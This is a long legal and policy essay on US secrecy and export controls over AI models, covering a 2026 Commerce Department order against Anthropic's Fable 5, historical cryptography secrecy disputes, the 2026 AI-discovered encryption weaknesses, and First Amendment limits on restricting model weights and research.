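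The broadest and weakest theory is that any use of the model counts as a release. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that using a hosted model is not a release, because the user gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS took a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

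The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which is also possible but laborious. BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

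The comparison is inexact because BIS wrote an explicit exception for object code but none for AI models. Even so, the essay's argument about ordinary users is stronger. Distillation produces a new model with different weights, and someone who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet learns almost nothing about how Anthropic built it.

The essay's suggestion that Fable 5 might be exempt as widely disseminated software is less convincing, because Anthropic let the public use the model but did not give anyone a copy.

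### The problem of scope and procedure

Even if access counts as an export, the military-intelligence provision concerns users in particular countries, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that provision to justify a worldwide licence requirement. The government could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a customer from anywhere. This reasonably supports looking beyond China, but it is weak grounds for cutting off Anthropic's Canadian or British employees, because the company already knows who they are.

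On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before it identified the models as an emerging technology. Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

Kessler told the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not require one. The Act partly supports the government, because it gives a notice to a single company as an example of an interim control. But it provides for such controls on technology that officials have already identified through the process the members described. If the department skipped that process, it would have to rely on the military-intelligence provision, which is poorly suited to a worldwide ban.

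Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS would define the worrying capabilities in technical terms and publish a temporary entry on the control list. Every developer would then know when it needed a licence.

### The Legion lawsuit and the Berman Amendment

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and bar the government from enforcing it.

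Legion argues that no statute authorised the order. Its complaint addresses both the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Lutnick did not cite the emergency law, but government lawyers might rely on it if the grounds he cited failed.

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988, bars the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict the import or export of informational materials, such as books, films and news reports. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied on the amendment when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. Legion argues that the amendment also protects Fable 5.

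The argument is plausible, but the Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions under the emergency law, reads the amendment as protecting only materials that already exist. A finished book clearly qualifies, but a model's answer may not, because the model generates it after the customer asks. The amendment also does not apply to the 2018 Act, so it would not restrict the government if a court accepted Lutnick's own grounds.

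Legion also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs President Trump had imposed under the emergency law, and according to Rasser the doctrine was central to that decision. The government has a better answer here than it had on tariffs, because Congress expressly told the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies. Legion can reply that Congress said nothing about switching off a commercial service for its users.

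No court appears to have ruled on the case. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so it can argue that there is nothing left to decide, much as it did against the Damnjanovics over their secrecy order. Legion could answer that the department could send another letter at any time, and quote Kessler's remark about the tools at his disposal. If the judge dismisses the case as moot, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same legal uncertainty.

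### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to technology covered by the regulations. The bill was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power under existing law.

The bill is useful but inconclusive evidence, because little can be inferred about what Congress meant in 2018 from one chamber's vote in 2026, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. BIS's own opinions on cloud software are stronger evidence against the order. If the bill became law, the government would no longer have to argue that answering a question releases a model's technology, but it would still have to decide which models to control and for which foreign users.

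### The effect on Americans

Americans lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that checked passports could have kept serving its American customers, including rivals who wanted to study the model. Lutnick's second letter also shows that the department can easily let chosen users back in.

The government could exploit this side effect by sending an order that takes effect before a company has time to check its users' nationalities. But that would work only until the company built a system to do so, and it would block use of the model but not keep its design secret. Under export law, Anthropic's American staff could still have discussed the training methods with other Americans throughout the 18 days.

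Another letter could not have stopped the company from publishing those methods either. Section 744.22 applies only to items that the regulations cover, and they stop covering unclassified technology once its owner publishes it without restrictions. To control published methods, BIS would first have to narrow this exclusion, as it did for gun files. Even then, the regulations would not stop a foreign laboratory from discovering the same methods on its own.

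## Independent discovery and voluntary withholding in cryptography

In the 1970s, American academics worked out methods of encryption that mathematicians at a British intelligence agency had already discovered and kept secret. British secrecy rules bound the agency's staff but not the Americans, who had never seen its papers. The NSA wanted legal power over such research, failed to get it, and settled for asking academics to submit their papers voluntarily. In 2026 it was again asking researchers to withhold findings, this time at AI companies whose models had found weaknesses in encryption.

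### Two discoveries of the same mathematics

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, which often meant sending a courier. James Ellis, an engineer at the British codebreaking agency GCHQ, wondered whether they could do without one. He drew on a wartime American report that described disguising telephone calls by having the listener add noise to the line and then subtract it. In January 1970 he argued in an internal paper that secure messages without a shared key were possible in principle, but he had no practical method.

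Clifford Cocks found a method of public-key encryption in November 1973, shortly after joining GCHQ. A colleague described the problem to him, and Cocks, who had studied number theory, solved it in an evening. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, *n*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *n*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily recover the message, but nobody knew a fast way to work out the primes from their product. In January 1974 Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, described a different method, which he later simplified.

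Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University knew nothing of this when they published *New Directions in Cryptography* in November 1976. Their method, essentially the same as Williamson's simplified one, lets two people agree on a key over a line that others can hear:

1. Both use a public prime *p* and a public number *g*, for example 23 and 5.
2. Each picks a secret power, say 6 and 15, raises *g* to it, divides by *p* and sends the remainder. They send 8 and 19.
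3. Each raises the number received to their own secret power and again takes the remainder. Both get 2, which is the key.

An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 and has to work backwards to one of the secret exponents. That is easy when *p* is 23 but was impractical for a prime with hundreds of digits.

In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote up the system now called RSA, a more general version of Cocks's method. *Scientific American* described it that August, and MIT offered the full report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.

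GCHQ had been less than seven years ahead of public researchers with the idea of public-key cryptography, and less than four years ahead with Cocks's method. It did not acknowledge the work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. For the last 20 years of that secrecy, the mathematics was publicly available, and GCHQ was hiding only that its staff had discovered it first.

A country that had Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb would still have needed plutonium, factories and test explosions, whereas someone who understood RSA needed only a computer. Cocks's experience also suggests that much of the difficulty was in knowing that the problem was worth trying, so an agency that reveals that a mathematical secret exists may give away a good part of it.

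### The NSA looks for legal authority

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. Writing from his home address and without mentioning his employer, he warned that researchers who published or presented work on cryptography might break the arms-export rules, which treated encryption equipment as munitions and covered technical data about it. The institute was about to hold an international symposium at Cornell University, where several researchers planned to present such work.

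Because of the letter, MIT held back copies of the RSA report while its lawyers considered the risk. Stanford's lawyers thought Hellman could lawfully speak and promised to defend him, but they were less sure they could protect his students. In October Hellman presented two students' papers himself. The government prosecuted nobody, and the NSA denied having asked Meyer to write.

The arms-export rules were a doubtful basis for controlling academic papers. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that applying the rules to private scientific research raised serious constitutional problems. The government could not classify most independent private research, because President Carter's classification order excluded it. The secrecy orders issued that year on Davida's cipher device and Nicolai's scrambler had depended on patent applications.

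Inman, the NSA's director, responded by asking for more power. In a January 1979 speech, he said critics thought the government had too much control over private work on codes, while he worried it had too little. He pointed to the Atomic Energy Act's control of Restricted Data as a possible model. Foreign governments could use published research to build codes that the NSA could not read, and it might also expose weaknesses in American codes.

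Inman's first concern was a weak argument for a law covering only Americans, because mathematicians elsewhere could publish the same results. He also treated the spread of good encryption as a loss, although banks and companies needed it to protect themselves. The NSA both reads foreign messages and protects American ones, and a discovery that helps with one task can harm the other.

The agency also tried to influence research through grants. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his proposed work on cryptography, and Inman telephoned to offer NSA money. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency might classify his results. After the dispute became public, the foundation agreed to keep supporting such research.

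### Voluntary review of papers

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. Hellman and Davida served on it. The group considered a compulsory system but in February 1981 recommended a voluntary one, as an experiment.

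Under the plan, the NSA would tell researchers which topics worried it and invite them to send manuscripts before publication. It would reply quickly and explain any request for changes as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could ask for an opinion from a five-member committee, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still publish regardless of the committee's advice.

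Davida was the only dissenter. He thought researchers would begin to censor themselves and that publication controls would weaken the protection of Americans' data. His colleagues hoped that cooperation would prevent a law. Their approach was probably reasonable, since researchers could refuse to submit papers without penalty and Congress never passed the law Inman had wanted.

Accounts from the scheme's early years suggest that researchers submitted dozens of papers and the NSA asked for changes to only a handful. The agency does not appear to have published a full count, and even one would leave out papers researchers never submitted and projects they quietly abandoned.

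The arrangement faded during the 1980s as public cryptography grew. The NSA could ask a few American professors for a favour, but it had no such relationship with the Europeans, Israelis and Japanese who were joining the field. New annual conferences let results spread quickly, and companies wanted encryption products to sell. Some MIT researchers sent papers to the NSA and to colleagues at the same time, which was cooperative in spirit but gave the agency little chance to stop them from circulating. Researchers who delayed publication also risked losing credit to rivals who published first.

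### A secret at IBM and a leak at Xerox

Companies sometimes kept quiet for longer than academics. In the early 1970s, IBM staff discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, while designing the cipher that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. Those patterns can reveal parts of the key.

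IBM strengthened its cipher, which became the Data Encryption Standard, against differential cryptanalysis and, after talks with the NSA, kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it in 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher, confirmed that IBM had known of the technique since 1974. He explained that publishing it would have weakened the American lead in cryptography.

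That secret lasted about 16 years, with no known legal order requiring it. Few people knew it, and IBM's own customers were already protected against the attack. But the secrecy left designers elsewhere unaware that they had to guard against it, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, proved very vulnerable.

In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher and one of the students whose papers Hellman had presented in 1977, designed fast encryption software. Xerox showed his paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers. John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, obtained one and posted it on the internet. Gilmore had made no promise to Xerox or the NSA, and the government did not prosecute him.

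### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011, but the remedy for the danger was much less certain. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

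The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects without classifying them, so President Reagan's 1985 directive barred the government from restricting the results unless a statute allowed it. The government turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only make recommendations. In December 2011 the board asked the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The journals agreed to wait, on condition that scientists who needed the details could still get them.

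Officials never found a workable way to share the details with selected people. Export controls and freedom of information law both complicated such a system. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in similar experiments, which ended up lasting about a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay.

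The board changed its mind in March, after it saw revised papers and heard more about the results. Fouchier explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board also heard that the mutations might help health agencies spot dangerous strains in the wild. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

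The board had delayed publication of the details for several months without any power to compel anyone. It could not have delayed them much longer if the authors and journals had lost patience. The Dutch government used a stronger tool, requiring Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest, received the licence in April, and then challenged the requirement in court. If the Dutch had refused, he could not lawfully have published the paper, even though the American board had changed its mind.

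### Weaknesses found by AI models in 2026

AI companies at first published their work on cryptography freely. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature method, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers thought the attack impractical.

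In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

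The government had given the first public warning three days earlier, on 2 December. The NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

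Outsiders still do not know how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the attacks broke them or only weakened the assumptions behind them. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the private conversations had begun in the summer, and that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

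The NSA wanted the companies to pause this research as well as keep quiet about existing results. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked for the pause partly for fear that China would steal the research, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. But Wheatley (2026), summarising a Reuters story in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that Anthropic had stopped in October, and Google and OpenAI in November.

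### No known legal order

There is no public evidence that a legal order required Anthropic or OpenAI to keep their methods secret or stop work, and they mention no such order in their statement. Wheatley calls the NSA's intervention a request in one sentence and an "order" in another, and dates the order to the week of the public warning. But he also reports that Anthropic had already stopped in October, so "order" is probably a loose description of the request.

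Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also relied on promises. According to Caputo and colleagues, he said the companies should act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". President Trump published that accord on 29 September, and six companies signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary.

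A secret order remains possible, since the Commerce Department does not publish its "is informed" letters. But such a letter would not stop Americans from doing the mathematics, and a secrecy order requires a patent application, which the companies had little reason to file. Classification probably does not cover the companies' own findings, though it could cover the NSA's assessment of them. Any employee with a clearance who read that assessment would then have to keep it secret.

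The companies were not entirely free to refuse, even without an order. In June the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline with a letter of doubtful legality. VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and he compared the NSA's unpublicised reviews to a secret regulatory regime. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may find it hard to refuse a request about mathematics.

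### How long the companies can stay quiet

The AI companies had better reasons to cooperate than the academics of 1977, whose careers depended on publishing. Anthropic and OpenAI protect their own systems with the cryptography in question, so an attacker who learned the companies' methods might use those methods against them. While they kept quiet, they could also work on switching to the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies moved that switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

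Others may take much longer. American and British authorities had set a goal of finishing the change by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). A short delay in publication could do much good if the methods stay secret until most organisations have changed their systems. Keeping the methods secret for years without repairing the systems would mainly benefit whoever found the weakness next.

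The number of people who could make the discovery may also be growing quickly. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. Wheatley reported that some experts think China's best models are only about 90 days behind America's. A Chinese company would not necessarily find the weaknesses in that time, because it would have to look in the right place and use enough computing power. But such a short gap makes IBM's 16 years of secrecy unlikely to be repeated.

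Other researchers learned from the public warning that there was something to find, and got clues about where to look. Within a day, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the NSA's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes him and Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince said he had been briefed and told readers to assume that the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA. Valsorda thought RSA might be safe for the time being. Both accounts narrow the search, though neither proves which algorithms are weak.

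Companies also struggle to keep their staff from hinting at a discovery. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen findings. Withholding the details also allowed rumours to spread. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley.

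System owners had little reason to replace vulnerable algorithms quickly without a convincing warning, but officials could not give one without also encouraging attackers. The NSA could have named the affected algorithms, which would have helped defenders decide what to replace first. Withholding the names makes more sense if a mathematician who knows which algorithm to study can easily reconstruct the attack.

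Government restrictions might cut voluntary cooperation short. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported that by 6 December the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit what commercial models could do. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as the source for these plans. Wheatley reported that the agency also wanted to see any new code-breaking discovery first.

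A clearance rule would probably shut foreign employees out of the research, including some who had begun it. They could take their knowledge to an employer abroad. Wheatley also reported that Anthropic's researchers were already frustrated by the pause, because Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objected that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math" and that outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA is acting to protect systems or to spy on them. If the companies share his suspicion, they may report their next discovery later or tell the agency less about it.

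The companies argue for continued research. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's commentary, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), for the view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the history of RSA supports it. Goldwasser's argument supports continuing to look for weaknesses more than it supports publishing each attack immediately, and the companies have kept their methods secret while calling for more research.

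Some reasons for secrecy would remain even after a complete change to new encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New encryption cannot protect a message recorded in 2025, so publishing the attack in 2031 could still expose old medical files or the names of intelligence sources. The companies would have to weigh the privacy of those old messages against other researchers' need to understand why the mathematics failed.

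## Constitutional limits on secrecy imposed on outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI kept their attacks on encryption secret without any known legal order. A company or researcher could refuse the next request and announce plans to publish a model's weights, or a paper on how to train one. To block publication, the government would need a law that lets it do so. That law would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fifth, which guarantees fair procedures and compensation for property the government takes.

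No court appears to have decided whether the government can forbid the publication of an AI model's weights or training methods. The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software.

### The encryption cases

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in two short computer programs, and later in English instructions that closely followed the programs. The State Department told him all of these were munitions and he needed a licence to export them. After he sued, the department decided that the paper did not need a licence.

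In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein, holding that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton then moved the licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules treated posting a program on the internet as an export. Bernstein challenged those rules too.

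In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges ruled for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher compared source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to a mathematician's equations. Cryptographers use source code to state a method exactly, and their colleagues can run the program to test it. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until someone translates it into object code, and that some "direct functionality" does not remove the protection given to speech. But she added that much software is not expressive.

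Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought most people want to use the code rather than discuss it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but would not have struck down the rules for everyone.

In September 1999, less than five months after issuing Fletcher's opinion, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his code. The best-known ruling that code can be speech therefore has no legal force, though other judges still cite its reasoning.

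Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work, but the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling that still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score. In the court's view, a program's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The Commerce Department had just amended its rules, so the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the restrictions were valid.

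The State Department let Philip Karn export a book on cryptography but classed a diskette containing the book's source code as a munition. Karn sued, and in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the decision because he thought the rule did not depend on the ideas in the code. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the licensing rules had changed.

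The distinction between book and diskette makes some sense if the government only wanted to slow the spread of ready-made tools, but it seems absurd if the aim was to hide the mathematics, since a foreign reader could type in the printed code.

Courts can also block the publication of code that they accept is speech. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function.

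### Are weights speech or a machine part?

A paper that explains a training technique in words and equations is plainly speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of model licensing and research classification, concludes that the First Amendment probably also protects the code for training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. Mark and Scher think a company's research might get somewhat less protection than a university's. They doubt that the First Amendment protects model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person wrote.

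*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) makes the best case for treating weights as a machine part. It argues that people do not use weights to express ideas to one another, and that even a skilled engineer cannot understand them by reading them. Instead, a computer uses them to turn a prompt into an answer, much as it runs object code.

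Rozenshtein borrows an example from fellow law professor Orin Kerr: giving someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but the padlock is still not speech. If an object became speech whenever people could learn from it, the First Amendment would cover almost everything. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also classify sharing weights as conduct.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis 2024) makes the best case for the other side, at least for models trained on language. Developers choose and weight other people's speech so that the model trained on it represents the world in a particular way. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that compiling other people's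 speech can itself be protected expression. Paradis does not think it matters that people can't read weights, because they can't read the marks on a compact disc either.

The comparison with a disc is weaker than it looks, because a player reproduces the performance that the musicians recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody chose in advance. The argument about selection is also stronger for a model's political slant than for its skill at finding software flaws.

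However, Rozenshtein's account leaves out that scientists also communicate by publishing weights, so that others can check their results and study how a model works inside. This resembles the testing that impressed Judge Fletcher. People still can't read the weights, but a ban on publishing any weights would hinder research as well as business.

Rozenshtein allows for some exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest regulation. He also accepts that a restriction might violate users' rights if it kept them from using models at all, but he notes that most people use models on a company's servers and never need the weights. Someone who runs an open model at home so that no company can read their questions does need them.

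EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argued in June 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as the old encryption rules, but it accepted that serious cybersecurity risks might justify limited regulation.

### Content, function and the tests that follow

A court could assume, without deciding, that weights are speech and then ask whether the government's rule is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule depends on the subject or message of the speech, while a content-neutral rule applies whatever the speaker says. This classification largely determines how much the government has to prove.

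| How a court sees the rule | Example | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of a product, with no speech involved | A ban on distributing weights, if weights are only a machine part | A conceivable legitimate reason (rational basis) |
| Content-neutral limit on speech | A ban on weights that can run automated attacks on computer networks | An important interest, real harm and a reasonably close fit (intermediate scrutiny) |
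| Content-based limit on speech | A ban on models that explain how to make a pathogen | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule (strict scrutiny) |
| Order against publication | An injunction against a paper on a training technique | Under Stewart's test from 1971, direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

The government would prefer to describe any control on model weights as a limit on their function. That description is convincing if officials fear that the model will break into networks by itself, but less so if they fear what readers will learn from its answers, because then the danger comes from the content. Mark and Scher think that safety tests for models could be treated as regulating either function or content, and they advise lawmakers to prepare for the stricter legal test.

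Even intermediate scrutiny requires evidence. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule will actually reduce them. If free models with the same ability are already online, the government will struggle to show that suppressing one more will reduce the harm.

Mark and Scher see support in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) for the view that restrictions on a model could survive strict scrutiny. In that case, an American group wanted to teach two organisations, one in Turkey and one in Sri Lanka, how to use international law and settle disputes peacefully. The US government had designated both as terrorist organisations. The Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid the training without proof that it would lead to an imminent attack. Mark and Scher infer that the government could also restrict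 a model because of future harms, especially if the model could help terrorists make biological weapons.

But the group in *Holder* planned to work directly with known terrorist organisations. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could ban independent speech, even if it benefited terrorists. Someone who posts model weights publicly is not working with anyone in particular. *Holder* would help the government more if a court treated the weights as equipment rather than speech.

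An injunction against a research paper would be harder to get. Mark and Scher note that the government could prove what hydrogen bombs do, but nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI when they wrote in September 2025. The encryption weaknesses found in 2026 give the government better evidence against papers that describe attacks on encryption, because a criminal could use a published method within days if the attack worked on ordinary computers.

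A training technique is further from any harm, because someone still has to gather data and chips, train a model and then misuse it. The government could reply that nobody can recall a dangerous technique once it is online, so waiting for immediate danger means waiting too long. That is a serious argument for prevention, but accepting it would require the court to relax the test.

### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

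Instead of banning publication, Congress could require developers to get a licence before they release a model. Mark and Scher call this approval regulation and compare it with the government's certification of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. The licence requirement could apply before training, before the release of weights or before a company offers access through an API.

If the licence restricts speech, the scheme needs safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that censored films:

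- The official must decide within a short, fixed period.
- The applicant must be able to get a prompt decision from a judge.
- The government, not the speaker, must go to court to stop the publication and must prove its case there.

The Ninth Circuit found that the encryption rules failed on these points. Officials had 90 days to decide on a licence or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. The rules also barred applicants from asking a court to review the final decision. Officials only had to consider whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. Fletcher cited evidence that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves, for fear of annoying the officials who would judge their next application.

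If a court decided that the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic restricted speech, the letter would probably fail under *Freedman* because it had no end date and gave no technical standard that Anthropic could meet.

A permit system that does not consider content does not need all these safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago rule requiring permits for large events in parks, because the rule gave officials clear grounds for refusal and let applicants go to court. Licensing model weights according to the model's measured ability to attack networks might therefore require simpler procedures than licensing research papers.

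Congress could probably write an AI licensing law that meets the *Freedman* test. For example, the law could give officials 30 days to examine a model, after which the developer could publish it unless the government had asked a judge to block publication. Such a law would be hard to apply in practice, because officials would have to find the danger and prove it within weeks, perhaps in a closed hearing.

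### When a researcher cannot know what is secret

Due process requires a law to make clear what it forbids, and courts are stricter about this when the law restricts speech. This is unusually difficult for secrecy laws, because rivals could learn what to look for from a precise public list of forbidden techniques. If the list is vague, careful researchers will avoid a much larger area than the government needs to protect. Bernstein exchanged letters with the State Department without learning exactly what its rules covered, and the department changed its position on his paper.

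Congress can reduce the vagueness problem by punishing only people who knew, or had good reason to know, that they were doing harm. In *Gorin v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the Espionage Act, partly because prosecutors had to prove intent or reason to believe that the information would injure the country or help a foreign one. Published categories of controlled items also help. The trial judge in *Junger* rejected a claim that the export rules were vague, according to Internet Library, although the appeals court later reversed his judgment because he had given code too little protection.

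The government can also warn a researcher personally, as it warned the editors of *The Progressive*, but the warning suggests that the technique is important.

The researcher or company should also get a fair hearing. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law under which the state suspended uninsured drivers' licences after an accident without first considering whether they might be at fault. Mark and Scher expect that an AI company with a licence would likewise be entitled to a hearing before losing it. A company that had never held a licence would have a weaker claim.

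In an emergency, officials can sometimes act before holding a hearing. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy food it believed was rotten and leave the owner to sue afterwards. Mark and Scher think courts would accept the same approach to a dangerous AI model. That is reasonable for shutting down a model on a company's servers, since the company can switch it back on if it wins. But a researcher whose paper the government holds back for a year may permanently lose the credit to a rival.

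### Why an executive order is not enough

Outsiders have not accepted the duties that bind federal employees and contractors, so the government needs a statute to silence them.

The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. If a president declared all private AI research classified without a statute authorizing it, the order would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

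Officials would therefore probably look for broad wording in an old law. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has made such wording harder to rely on. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that the EPA could not use a vague phrase in the Clean Air Act to push the country's power stations away from coal. The Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress and which Legion invoked in its lawsuit over Fable 5. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation.

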